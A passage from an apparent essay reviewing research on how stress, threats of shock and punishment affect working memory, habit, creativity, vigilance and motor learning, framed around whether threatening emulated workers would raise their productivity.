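As in the shock experiment, anxiety impaired memory for positions whether the task was easy or hard. With digits, it impaired performance on the harder tasks but not the easy one. Dunger and colleagues point out that no one knows how hard reversing digits is compared with a 3-back task. Both patterns could be correct if anxiety most impairs performance on moderately demanding tasks, because they need much of working memory but leave some free for worry. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and testing it would require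 an experiment with several levels of difficulty on one scale.

People also found the tasks more effortful while breathing carbon dioxide. They took 64 seconds instead of 58 on a test of switching between numbers and letters, but the difference was not significant. Carbon dioxide also makes people breathe harder, and 28 of the 30 correctly guessed which day they had received it. Some of the harm may therefore have come from discomfort or from expecting to do badly.

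There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the n-back task. *The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval* notes that threats of shock have consistently impaired performance on it, but that it is unclear whether they also impair performance on other memory tests. The task also measures a person's ability less reliably than tests of how long a list they can repeat. A newer study, *When Threat Comes from Within*, used a different task and milder threats than shock. People had to remember letters while exploring a virtual mansion, expecting either a sudden fright or the loss of points they had earned. The study reported that anticipating a threat impaired working memory.

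### What happens in the brain?

The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten has proposed that stress impairs working memory through two chemicals, noradrenaline and dopamine. When someone has to remember a letter shown on a screen, cells in the prefrontal cortex maintain the memory by exciting one another after the letter disappears. Moderate amounts of noradrenaline and dopamine help them do this. Under stress, the brain releases much more of both, which weakens the connections between the cells, and the memory starts to fade. Too little of either chemical is also harmful, so working memory should be best at moderate levels. Much of the evidence comes from monkeys and rats, in which drugs that block these effects can protect working memory.

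Cortisol acts more slowly. The adrenal glands release it into the blood, which carries it to the brain. There it binds to receptors in the prefrontal cortex and elsewhere. In the experiments by Smeets and colleagues, people who had held a hand in cold water had no more cortisol than the others one minute later. They had clearly more after 20 minutes and still had more after 50.

Stress acts through one fast process and one slow one, so its effect on memory could change from minute to minute. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, write that working memory suffers mainly in the first 10 minutes after acute stress and again after more than 25 minutes. Researchers begin their tests at different times, which could help explain why experiments disagree. Shields and Yonelinas also found that the harm to working memory was greater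 in studies with a longer delay between the start of stress and the test. However, they compared different studies, and they recommend varying the delay within one experiment.

Cortisol does not seem to explain the effects by itself. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas compared stress with cortisol given as a drug and found strikingly different effects on executive functions. Studies in which stress raised cortisol more did not find larger effects. Cortisol may matter mainly in combination with the body's faster response to stress. In a 2005 experiment by Elzinga and Roelofs, which Shields and Yonelinas cite, cortisol impaired working memory only when that faster response was also active.

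Brain scans do not always show the weakened prefrontal activity that a simple account of stress would predict. Guo and colleagues found that prefrontal activity during the 3-back task rose after stress and fell in the comparison group. They suggest that people under stress may have been compensating, but accept that their results do not prove it. Their method measures blood oxygen, which shows how active a region is but not how well it is holding information.

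### Does stress turn people towards habit?

If stress weakens the prefrontal cortex, it might leave people more dependent on habit. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if a person chooses it for its result, and habitual if a familiar situation triggers it whether or not the person still wants the result. Someone who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job is acting out of habit. A worker who relied on habit under threat would keep following an old procedure after the reason for it had gone.

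The psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf reported such a shift in 2009 and 2010. In the procedure, as Smeets and colleagues describe it, people chose between pairs of symbols on a screen and learned which symbol often brought a sip of chocolate milk and, in other trials, which often brought orange juice. They then ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Finally, they chose between the symbols again, but neither drink came, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

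People who choose a symbol to get the food it stands for should lose interest in the symbol once they have eaten enough of that food. In the original experiments, unstressed people did, but people who had held a hand in cold water kept choosing the symbol. This happened whether the cold water came before the learning (2009) or after the meal (2010).

Smeets and colleagues repeated both experiments with larger samples of 80 and 95 people. They registered their plans in advance and obtained the original materials from the lead author, who also answered their questions. Stress did not make people rely more on habit in either experiment, and statistical tests gave strong evidence that it had no such effect.

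But the replications are inconclusive, because the unstressed people did not behave in a goal-directed way either. They showed no clear preference for the drink that did not match the meal they had just eaten, so the replications could not test whether stress removes that preference. The meal itself may explain this. In the first replication, average hunger fell from 57 to 8 on a 100-point scale, and people liked both drinks less, so they had little reason to prefer one. This explanation fits the second replication less well, because people there did find the drink matching their meal less pleasant than the other.

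Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) that this is a wider problem. If a meal doesn't make a reward less attractive, a person who keeps choosing the reward may still want it, and researchers will mistake this for a habit.

Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, avoided the problem by not using food. Their 129 volunteers first learned which of two keys would turn the screen blue or orange when a particular picture appeared. Half then underwent either the Trier test or cold water combined with mental arithmetic. Next, everyone practised one key for each of eight pictures, 98 times per picture. Pressing the right key earned points for some pictures and prevented a loss of points for others. In the last part, points no longer mattered and people again had to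 produce a given colour, which sometimes required the key they had practised and sometimes the other one.

In a study by Zwosta and colleagues, people made more mistakes and responded more slowly when they needed the key they had not practised, so the training had created habits that the test could detect. Stress did not make these habits stronger, whether people had learned them to earn points or to avoid losing them. The data were about five times more likely if stress had no effect than if it had one. There was also no sign that stress made people more habitual if their cortisol had risen most or they reported more chronic stress, although earlier studies had suggested that it might affect only such people.

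This is the best evidence against a general shift towards habit, but it is a weaker guide to threatened workers because the final part began roughly 40 minutes after the stressful procedure ended, when nobody faced any further threat.

Other results still support the original claim. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* found that, after long training, people under stress more often chose an action whose reward had lost its value. Their brain activity suggested that they processed the outcome less and the response more.

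The type of stress might explain some of the disagreement. *Experimentally induced and real-world anxiety have no demonstrable effect on goal-directed behaviour* points out that the early studies that found a shift had combined cold water with an unfriendly observer, a combination that raises cortisol more than cold water alone. Studies that used only cold water or only a social test had not found a shift. Smeets and colleagues used the combination and found no shift, but their test had little chance of detecting one. The anxiety study found no demonstrable effect on goal-directed behaviour, whether researchers induced the anxiety or people were anxious in everyday life.

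## Does pressure help or harm creative work?

Stress could make people worse at finding new ideas even if it does not turn them towards habit. In laboratory experiments, it does make them slightly worse on average, although mild pressure may do no harm. Studies of employees have produced less consistent results.

### How researchers measure creativity

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both new and useful. Laboratories test for this with a few standard tasks.

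In the alternative uses test, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object, often in a few minutes. For example, someone might suggest using a brick to build a wall, a chimney or a barbecue, to hold a door open, or to make red pigment. Researchers would count five ideas (fluency) but three kinds of idea (flexibility), because the first three uses are all for building. They also score how unusual the ideas are (originality). A frightened person might list just as many uses but show less flexibility, because all of them are for building.

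In the remote associates test, people see three words, such as "fall", "melon" and "tap", and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "water". Insight problems are puzzles that people usually get stuck on until they see them differently. In the best-known one, people have to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of drawing pins. The solution is to empty the box and pin it to the wall as a shelf. In other studies, people make something, such as a story, a collage or a plan for a new product, and experts rate it.

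Tasks with rated products come closest to design work, because people have to turn an idea into something others can judge. Solving an insight problem resembles realising that a mistaken assumption has been hiding a fault in a program. The alternative uses test is like the start of a brainstorming session, except that nobody has to find out whether the ideas work. The remote associates test is the least like research, since the experimenter already knows the answer. None of these tasks requires people to choose a problem worth solving or to give up on an approach after weeks of effort.

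### Evaluation and lack of control

*The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) combined 76 experiments, which included 82 separate samples. Mild evaluation made people more creative than in the control conditions, while strong evaluation made them less creative. A designer might therefore be more creative when a colleague will look at a sketch, and less creative in front of a hostile panel.

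Creativity also fell steadily the less control people believed they had over the outcome, as *The Creative Brain Under Stress* explains.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis that uses a method that allows for several results coming from the same study. Overall, stress reduced creativity (d = −0.20). Social threats, such as tests, competition and evaluation, together had no significant effect (d = −0.08), although tests alone did reduce creativity. Other stressors, including time pressure and physical stress, did more harm (d = −0.45), enough to move the average person to about the 33rd percentile of an unstressed group.

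The two analyses agree more than their main results suggest. Huang and Yu found that mild social threats slightly raised creativity and severe ones significantly lowered it, so a mixture of the two can average near zero. For example, if mild threats had an effect of +0.10 and severe ones −0.26, an equal number of each would give an average of −0.08.

The two analyses differ on whether mild evaluation helps, because the small benefit in the newer one was not statistically significant. The conclusion that severe evaluation does harm is safer. But the newer analysis probably includes many of the same experiments as the older one, so it is not a fully independent check. Both also compare mild threats in some experiments with severe threats in others, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

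Even with achievable quotas, Caplan's ems would face evaluation far more severe than anything in these experiments, where the worst outcome was usually embarrassment.

### Anxiety and mood

Anxious people also tend to do worse on creative tasks. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship of State and Trait Anxiety* (Byron and Khazanchi, 2011) found this across 59 samples. The strength of the relationship depended on the task's complexity, whether it used words or pictures, and whether researchers measured passing anxiety or an anxious personality. Byron and Khazanchi argue that anxiety and creative work compete for the same mental resources, much as worry competes with mental arithmetic for working memory.

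Other unpleasant moods may not have the same effect. Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad (2008), in *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research*, combined 102 results, which they reported as correlations (r). For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to an effect size by

d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

People in a positive mood were more creative than people in a neutral one (r = 0.15, or a d of about 0.30). The average person in a positive mood would therefore be at about the 62nd percentile of the neutral group. Creativity did not differ significantly between negative and neutral moods (r = −0.03), or between positive and negative moods when studies compared them directly (r = 0.04), so the advantage of a good mood is far from certain.

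The average for negative moods also combines moods with different effects. Sadness had no clear relationship with creativity, but fear and anxiety were associated with lower creativity, especially lower flexibility. Fear may still help people produce ideas by making them persevere, as De Rooij and Jones (2013) point out in *Mood and Creativity*. Among pleasant moods, energetic ones such as happiness helped more than relaxation. Joyful eagerness therefore looks better for creative work than anxious fixation, the other mood that Bostrom thought might be most productive.

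Anger may have the opposite effect to fear. *The relationship between anger and creative performance* (2025) found that anger seems to increase creativity, particularly when people are thinking of ways to do harm. If an owner's threats make workers angry as well as afraid, the workers might be most creative when planning sabotage.

Being shut out by a group, a common punishment, is also associated with lower creativity. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between social exclusion and creativity* (Zhang, Lin and Sun, 2025) found a correlation of −0.19 in data from 22,781 people.

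### Time pressure in the laboratory and at work

A tight deadline can cause stress, but it also leaves people less time to think. Someone who thinks of two uses for a brick every minute will list 20 in ten minutes but only 10 in five, so their score halves even if they stay calm and think just as well. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, a meta-analysis of how test conditions affect creativity scores, found that longer time limits help. Time pressure was the most harmful stressor for adults in Huang and Yu's analysis, but some of that harm may come from having less time rather than from stress.

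For *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), Teresa Amabile of Harvard Business School and her colleagues Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer analysed more than 9,000 daily diary entries by 177 people in 22 project teams at seven American companies. People rated the time pressure they had felt that day and described their work, and the researchers looked for signs of creative thinking in the entries. People were 45% less likely to think creatively on the days with the most pressure than on other days. Some still thought creatively on such days, typically when they could concentrate on one problem that they believed was important.

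In Harvard Gazette's *HBS’s Teresa Amabile ‘tracks creativity in the wild’* (2005), Amabile concludes more broadly that people don't become more creative because of more money, a sudden deadline or the thought that their job depends on the result. This supports Hanson, but diaries cannot show that pressure caused the drop in ideas. The busiest days may also have had the most meetings and interruptions, and people in a hurry may leave ideas out of their diaries.

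Later studies of employees have found mixed results. *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) lists some in which creativity fell with time pressure, some in which it rose, and some in which it peaked at a moderate level. The peak may appear only in certain people. Among 170 employees of a manufacturing company, it appeared in those who were open to new experiences and whose supervisors and coworkers supported their creativity.

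Zhang and colleagues suspected that researchers had been mixing two kinds of creativity. Radical creativity produces groundbreaking ideas, such as a new battery chemistry, while incremental creativity makes small, practical improvements to what already exists, such as wasting less material in a battery factory. Radical ideas often depend on knowledge from outside the organisation, which takes a long time to find and may be useless. People in a hurry are therefore likely to give up the search quickly. Asking a colleague is faster, so moderate pressure might encourage it, although under extreme pressure people may not do that either.

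Data from 203 employees and their supervisors fitted these predictions. Employees under more time pressure searched less outside the organisation, and this was linked to lower radical creativity, though less so for employees who planned far ahead. Employees consulted sources inside the organisation most under moderate pressure, which was linked to higher incremental creativity. The researchers collected the data at different times but did not vary the pressure, so something else about the jobs could explain the pattern.

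Time pressure may also both help and harm the same person's creativity. In *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, Yu and Wang (2022) followed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors. Employees under more time pressure tended to be more burned out, which was linked to lower creativity. But they also tended to do more job crafting, which means reshaping their own work, and this was linked to higher creativity. A worker with no freedom to reorganise the job would lose the benefit of job crafting.

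### What the workplace meta-analyses show

When researchers pool the workplace studies, the average effect of time pressure almost disappears. Yuan, Wu and Xie (2024), in *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.03 with employees' creative performance, from 44 samples and 14,694 people. Wang, Lan and Li (2022), in *Challenge-hindrance stressors and innovation*, found 0.01. They also looked at other sources of stress at work:

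| Source of stress | Samples | People | Correlation with innovation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex work | 21 | 6,031 | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Time pressure | 18 | 6,397 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| Workload | 7 | 1,488 | −0.01 | −0.19 to 0.18 |
| Unclear or conflicting roles | 12 | 2,691 | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 |
| Job insecurity | 17 | 5,979 | −0.09 | −0.23 to 0.04 |

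Job insecurity is the closest of these to a threat of punishment. On average, it had a slightly negative relationship with innovation, but results varied greatly between studies, and the interval includes zero. Complex work had by far the strongest relationship with innovation, and it may help by giving people more opportunities to be creative rather than by putting them under stress.

Although the average association between time pressure and creativity is near zero, Yuan and colleagues found that it was slightly negative among employees who depended little on their teammates (−0.10) and slightly positive among those who depended on them a great deal (0.13). A shared deadline may encourage people to help one another, while someone working alone just has less time.

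The link between pressure and innovation also depends on how researchers measure it. Wang and colleagues studied "challenge" stressors, demands such as complex work that people may see as a chance to grow. These stressors had a correlation of 0.22 with innovation when employees rated their own innovation, but 0.12 when supervisors rated it. The correlation was also 0.22 when researchers measured stress and innovation at the same time, but 0.08 when they measured them at different times. People who enjoy their jobs may describe both the challenges and their own ideas favorably, which would make pressure look more useful than it is.

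Employees' goals may matter more than their deadlines. *Achievement Goal Orientation and Employee Creativity* (Nandi and Watts, 2025) combined studies of employees' goals and creativity. Employees who wanted to learn and improve tended to be more creative (r = 0.29), and so did those who wanted to show how good they were, though the relationship was weaker (r = 0.15). Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to be less creative (r = −0.10). This negative relationship was weaker in younger employees and stronger in those who had been with their organisation longer.

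A boss who punishes failure probably encourages people to avoid looking incompetent. If so, the main harm might be that they stop trying to learn. But these are correlations, so they don't show how much creativity would fall if a boss began making threats. Creative people may find it easier to enjoy learning because they are good at it, and the relationship between creativity and learning goals was stronger when employees rated their own creativity than when supervisors rated it.

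### From short tasks to months of work

*Acute Stress Shapes Creative Cognition in Trait Anxiety* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows the limits of laboratory evidence. Fifty-two people, aged about 19 on average, took the alternative uses and remote associates tests before and after the Trier Social Stress Test. Everyone took the stress test, so practice could also have changed their scores. Better experiments include an unstressed group, but they still measure only a few minutes of thinking about problems that nobody needs to solve.

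Students may also respond differently from other people. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* found that telling people what kind of answers to give affected originality more in people outside college than in college students. In Huang and Yu's analysis, competition reduced children's creativity but seemed to help adolescents and adults.

Laboratory tasks therefore support only the claim that severe evaluation and lack of control make people worse at producing ideas in the short term. They are poor evidence about a research project lasting months. A scientist can try again after a bad morning and discard weak ideas before anyone sees them. But a frightened scientist might choose a safe problem at the start, and thinking clearly later would not make up for that. The workplace studies involve real projects, but they cannot separate the effects of pressure from those of the job, and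 employees who found the pressure unbearable could have left.

Average scores can also be misleading when most of the value comes from a few exceptional ideas, because a small drop in the average can mean a large drop in the number of those ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and only ideas at least 3 standard deviations above average are breakthroughs. About 1 idea in 740 will qualify. If stress lowers the quality of every idea by 0.20 standard deviations, only about 1 in 1,460 will reach the same threshold, so about half of the breakthroughs will be lost.

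But if stress lowered the average by the same amount and also made the quality of ideas 10% more variable, breakthroughs would be more common than without stress, at about 1 idea in 550. An owner who could run many copies of a worker and keep only the best idea would care more about this variation than about the average. To measure it, experimenters would have to compare the spread of scores with and without stress, as well as the averages.

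## When do fear and avoidance improve performance?

Many jobs need few new ideas. A night guard, a quality inspector or a chemical plant operator mostly watches and follows procedures, and a single lapse can cost more than months of good work earn. The best argument for aversive motivation is that it suits such jobs. Fear may keep people alert and stop them acting on impulse, and a penalty gives them a reason to correct mistakes quickly. An owner might then want Bostrom's "anxious fixation" on avoiding mistakes. Laboratory experiments support parts of this argument.

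### Avoiding something without being afraid of it

The psychologist Andrew Elliot distinguishes approach motivation, which directs effort at reaching a good outcome, from avoidance motivation, which directs it at preventing a bad one. Two students may revise equally hard for an exam, one to get a top mark and the other to avoid failing. In his regulatory focus theory, E. Tory Higgins makes a related distinction between a promotion focus, a concern with growth and gains, and a prevention focus, a concern with safety and duty. The two distinctions do not match perfectly, since a student who aims for a top mark because her parents expect it is approaching a good outcome with a prevention focus.

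People can try to avoid something without being afraid. Someone who checks that the oven is off before leaving home wants to prevent a fire but is usually calm. People can also be afraid without being able to avoid anything, like airline passengers in bad turbulence.

Experimenters can separate fear from avoidance in much the same way. If electric shocks come at random, people are afraid but cannot prevent the shocks by working well. If people lose a little money for each mistake, they have something to avoid but little to fear. Caplan's ems would have a lot to fear and would have to work well to avoid it. Few experimenters have tried to imitate that combination.

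Some tasks themselves encourage a prevention focus. *Task type as a moderator of positive/negative feedback effects on motivation* found that people see creative tasks as promotion tasks, and tasks that need vigilance and attention to detail as prevention tasks. On promotion tasks, people did better after positive feedback than after negative feedback (d = 0.67), in a test with only 55 people. The theory predicts the reverse for prevention tasks such as proofreading, where people should do better after negative feedback.

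### Holding back an automatic response

In *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013) tested whether fear helps people hold back an automatic response. Twenty-two people saw a symbol every two seconds and had to press the space bar for "=" but do nothing for "O", which appeared less than one time in ten. Pressing soon became automatic, so people often pressed for "O" by mistake. In half of the blocks, they could get a mildly painful shock at any moment, regardless of how they responded.

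People correctly held back from pressing 79% of the time under threat of shock and 70% of the time in safety, about 30% fewer mistakes under threat, and they pressed just as quickly when they did respond. Because good performance could not prevent the shocks, the improvement probably came from fear itself. People had more anxious thoughts under threat but fewer thoughts about unrelated things. Robinson and colleagues think anxiety made it easier to stop an action, though they do not rule out better perception or greater alertness.

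*Towards an emotional 'stress test'* (Aylward and Robinson, 2017) and *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition* (Mkrtchian, Roiser and Robinson, 2017) each confirmed the benefit in a larger experiment. But *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition* (Aylward, Valton and colleagues, 2017) replaced the symbols with happy and fearful faces and found no benefit at either of two public events.

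| Experiment | People | Held back correctly, safe → under threat | Speed of pressing under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | 22 | 70% → 79% | No clear change |
| Aylward and Robinson | 50 | 64.1% → 68.5% | 10 milliseconds slower |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | 61 | About 6.5 points higher | 4 milliseconds slower |
| Aylward and colleagues, first event | 46 | 73.5% → 75% (not significant) | Slower |
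| Aylward and colleagues, second event | 55 | 39.5% → 39.5% | Slower |

The larger experiments found smaller gains than the original, and slightly slower responses, so some of the benefit may be ordinary caution. In the experiment with 50 people, threat cut mistakes by about 12% and slowed responses by about 3%. That trade-off could still be worthwhile if each mistake might cause an accident.

The experiments with faces were shorter and took place in noisy rooms, which made a benefit harder to detect. Aylward and colleagues suggest that the faces made even the safe periods stressful. Robinson and colleagues cite other experiments in which people got worse at holding back when the task items were themselves threatening. A worker whose screen showed a running total of mistakes and penalties might therefore lose the benefit.

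Fear may also help people correct an impulse while making them worse at planning ahead. Yang, Miskovich and Larson (2018), in *State Anxiety Impairs Proactive but Enhances Reactive Control*, gave 61 students the Stroop colour-naming test. Under threat of shock, the students made fewer mistakes when a word named a different colour from the one it was shown in (d = 0.39). They also had to press a particular key whenever the letter X followed the letter A. They could use the first letter to prepare their response, but they did so less under threat. The Stroop result is uncertain, because *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of threat-of-shock experiments, lists some in which threat improved Stroop performance, some in which it impaired it, and some in which it had no specific effect.

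Holding back can also be the wrong response. In a second task by Mkrtchian and colleagues, people had to press a key if a chequerboard had more squares of a certain colour. In one version, they lost ten points for wrongly failing to press but only one for wrongly pressing. Threat of shock made correct presses slightly slower in this version, though it did not make people less accurate. It did not slow them when they were earning points or had more to lose by pressing. The researchers suggest that danger triggers an inborn tendency to freeze, which interferes when people must act to avoid a loss. Caplan's ems would usually be in that position, because they could avoid pain only by producing something.

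*Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* reports two experiments in which people in a simulated gunfight had to shoot opponents who drew a gun but not those who drew a phone. Threat of shock made them faster and more accurate at shooting armed opponents. In the larger experiment, it also made them shoot more of the opponents who drew phones.

Fear may favour the defensive response that fits the danger, such as freezing or attacking, and so improve performance when that response happens to be correct. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it would be hard to say in advance which defensive response fits a task such as working on a spreadsheet.

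Most of these shocks came regardless of performance. In *Tired and out of control*, people got a shock whenever they responded too slowly, which is closer to Caplan's threats. The threat made people faster at stopping an action, although the researchers had expected it to make them worse. So a penalty for slowness did not make people more impulsive, at least in a simple task.

### Watching for rare signals

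Fear appears to direct attention outwards. *Threat of shock increases excitability and connectivity of the intraparietal sulcus* cites experiments in which threat of shock helped people monitor their surroundings for something unusual, and others in which it impaired working memory. The paper proposes that fear reduces lapses of attention but lets distractions into working memory more easily.

The benefit of fear may depend on how much a person has to watch. Robinson and colleagues cite work in which threat of shock made people worse at searching complex displays but not simple ones. Fear might therefore help a guard watch one warning light but make him worse at watching forty camera feeds.

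A frightened person may also report more dangers without being any better at recognising them. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* explains that treating everything as a threat can make sense when missing a real one would be disastrous. To tell readiness to report from the ability to recognise, psychologists calculate

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

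where the hit rate is the share of real signals a person reports, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items they report, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling the two apart.

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 parts, of which 10 are faulty. When calm, she finds 7 of the faults and wrongly rejects 20 good parts. When frightened, she finds 9 faults and wrongly rejects 99 good parts. Her d′ is about 2.6 both times, so fear has not improved her ability to tell faulty parts from good ones. She finds two more faults but wrongly rejects 79 more good parts, which is worthwhile only if missing a fault is at least about 40 times as bad as rejecting a good part. Her employer could get the same result without frightening her by asking her to reject any part she has doubts about.

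Most monitoring jobs last for hours, while the experiments on holding back took 15 to 18 minutes at most. People typically get worse at long, dull monitoring tasks as their alertness falls. These tests were too short to show whether fear would prevent this decline or people would get used to the threat.

Participants in these experiments also weren't asked to proofread or to check their own work. Fear may help a proofreader notice small oddities, but it may also make it harder to remember how a name was spelled three pages earlier.

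### Punishment and learning to move

Punishment can help people adjust a movement. Galea, Mallia and colleagues (2015), in *The dissociable effects of punishment and reward on motor learning*, had people reach towards targets on a screen while the cursor moved 30° away from the true direction of their hand. To hit the target, they had to learn to aim 30° the other way. Researchers often describe this kind of learning with the equation

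next correction = a × current correction + b × error,

where a is the share of the correction that people keep from one reach to the next, and b is how strongly they respond to the error they have just seen. If a is 0.96 and b is 0.05, someone who starts with no correction will have learned about 10° of it after ten reaches. If b is 0.10, they will have learned about 17°.

One group earned more money the closer they came to the target, a second lost more money the further they missed it, and a third got random points with no value. The punished group learned fastest. When the researchers hid the cursor so people could no longer see their errors, the rewarded group kept more of what they had learned. The researchers found the same two differences when they repeated the experiment with a single target.

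In additional groups, negative points sped up learning even when people knew the points would not affect their pay, but negative points given at random did not speed it up. People therefore needed feedback that tracked their mistakes, but they did not need to lose money. This is good evidence for prompt, accurate criticism, but it is not evidence that pain would work better.

Later experiments have cast doubt on how general these effects are. *Punishment Feedback Impairs Memory and Changes Cortical Feedback-Related Potentials During Motor Learning* again found that punishment sped up learning and weakened memory. *Pharmacological Dopamine Manipulation Does Not Alter Reward-Based Improvements in Memory Retention* confirmed that reward improved memory in 96 people. But *The effect of combining punishment and reward* found that reward alone helped neither learning nor memory. Punishment alone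 sped up early learning, and people who received both had an advantage throughout the feedback period.

Some experiments have also failed to find the effect on speed. Otake, Senta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of individual differences in motor learning under reinforcement contexts*, used a similar task with 64 people and found that punishment and reward led to about the same performance during learning. Roth, Lokesh and colleagues (2024), in *Punishment Leads to Greater Sensorimotor Learning But Less Movement Variability*, tested 68 people who could not see their hands and knew only whether they had hit or missed. The punished people learned no faster but eventually adjusted further. Their movements also varied less, which counts against the idea that punishment works by making people try more things. *Reward enhances motor adaptation learning in acute stroke patients* found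 that punishment led to poorer performance than reward in people who had recently had a stroke.

An early advantage can also disappear with practice. In *The effects of reward and punishment*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 48 beginners to bounce a ping-pong ball on a paddle for up to 30 seconds at a time.

| Average number of bounces | Reward | Punishment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, day 1 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
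| Training, day 2 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 14.5 |
| Training, day 3 | 32.1 | 23.0 | 19.8 |
| Final test, with no reward or punishment | 75.9 | 25.9 | 46.1 |

The scoring may explain part of the punished group's early lead. Someone who improved from ten bounces to eleven saved ten points in the punishment group but gained only five in the reward group, so punished beginners had a stronger incentive. Each later step was worth five points in both groups, so the scoring does not explain why the punished group then fell so far behind. Each group had only 16 people, and a larger experiment might show a smaller gap.

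### The extra effort of avoidance

People who are trying to avoid failure can do creative work, but it seems to take them more effort. Roskes, De Dreu and Nijstad (2012), in *Necessity is the mother of invention*, compared approach and avoidance motivation in five experiments. People with avoidance motivation could be as creative as those with approach motivation only when creativity helped them reach their goal. They relied more on persistence and less on flexible thinking, found creative tasks harder, and felt more drained afterwards.

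If avoidance makes people replace flexibility with deliberate effort, they should need more working memory. Roskes, De Dreu and Nijstad tested this by giving people something to remember during a creative task. The extra load impaired performance more in people with avoidance motivation. A threat of pain could therefore harm performance in two ways, by making people rely more on working memory and by causing fear that leaves less of it available.

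*Motivated creativity* (2013), a dissertation on the same research, adds that people with avoidance motivation can excel when their effort is likely to prevent failure. This favours Caplan, since accurate quotas would assure workers that effort would prevent failure. But the quota would have to reward creativity itself, because these results suggest that frightened workers would choose a dull solution to save effort if it met the quota.

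It is less certain why avoidance is tiring. Elliot, Schüler and colleagues (2013) argue that it depletes the mental resources people need for self-control. In 2016, however, 23 laboratories jointly tested the broader theory that self-control uses up a limited resource, and found almost no effect. People may feel drained after creative work for another reason, such as having tried harder.

Elliot and colleagues also report that avoidance motivation does the most harm in tasks that need flexible thinking, and over the long run. In *Why Is Avoidance Motivation Problematic, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Roskes, Elliot and De Dreu propose three ways to reduce the harm. One is to remove sources of stress, but an owner who used terror to create avoidance motivation would be adding a source of stress.

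Meta-analyses consistently find that people who aim to outperform others tend to achieve more, while those who aim not to do worse than others (an avoidance goal) tend to achieve less, according to *A regulatory focus perspective on performance goals' effects on achievement* (Świątkowski and Dompnier, 2020). In the paper's six studies, with 749 people, a goal's effect depended on whether it fitted the focus that the situation encouraged, either achieving gains or preventing losses. Avoidance goals may therefore do less harm in work that is mainly about preventing losses.

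Nandi and Watts found that avoidance goals at work are also associated with slightly lower creativity. But most research of this kind relies on self-reports, including the 77 studies of promotion and prevention focus at work combined in *A meta-analysis of the regulatory focus nomological network*. Someone who is already doing badly has more reason to worry about failure, so a link between worry and poor work does not show that the worry came first.

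### Which tasks might benefit?

| Task | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Threat of shock can reduce lapses when there is little to watch, but may do harm when there is a lot. It may also cause more false alarms. The tests on holding back lasted less than 20 minutes. |
| Proofreading | These experiments did not test it. People see detailed work as a prevention task, so criticism may help, but that is not evidence for fear. |
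| Routine control | Threat of shock often helps people hold back an automatic response. Accurate negative feedback sometimes speeds up the correction of movements. Fear may slow people who must act to avoid a loss. |
| Open-ended search | In short tasks, people avoiding failure can be as creative as others if creativity serves their goal, but they find it harder and more draining. |
| Learning a new domain | These experiments did not test it directly. Avoidance goals go with lower achievement, and punished beginners at ping-pong led on the first day but were far behind by the third. |

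## What does stress do to thinking when it lasts for months?

A threat that keeps a worker alert for 20 minutes may not do so for a year. The body responds to danger by making energy available immediately and putting off digestion, growth and repair. This does little harm if the danger soon passes, but the harm builds up if the response rarely switches off. The neuroscientist Bruce McEwen called the accumulated wear on the body and brain "allostatic load".

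Suppose threats raise a worker's output by 10% in the first month, but the effect falls by 4 percentage points every month as the strain builds. The monthly effects are then +10, +6, +2, −2, −6 and −10, which add up to zero over six months. An owner who tried the threats for only three months would think they worked. Caplan's owner could avoid this mistake by testing the copies for longer. If ems ran a thousand times as fast as humans, a test that lasted a year for them would take about nine hours.

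### The stress hormone system

When the brain detects a threat, a region called the hypothalamus releases a hormone that travels to the pituitary gland. The pituitary then releases a second hormone, which travels through the blood to the adrenal glands and makes them release cortisol (or corticosterone, in rats and mice). Cortisol limits its own production by acting on the brain and the pituitary to reduce the first two hormones.

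In a simple model of this feedback loop,

cortisol level = drive / (1 + strength of the brake),

where the drive is the level that the threat would produce without any brake. If the drive is 100 and the strength of the brake is 4, the level is 20. If the strength falls to 1.5, the same threat produces a level of 40. The prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, both help to apply the brake. Chronic stress can shrink nerve branches in both, so it may also make later threats more harmful.

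### Animals that ignore results

In 2009 Dias-Ferreira and colleagues exposed rats to three weeks of unpredictable stress, then trained them, along with unstressed rats, to press levers for food pellets or sugar. Akst describes two tests in *Stressed brains rely on habit*. In the first, the rats ate their fill of the food they had been working for. The unstressed rats then stopped pressing, but the stressed rats carried on. In the second, one lever brought pellets and the other brought sugar, and the experimenters then began giving one of the two foods away. The unstressed rats chose the lever for the food they still had to earn, while the stressed rats showed no preference.

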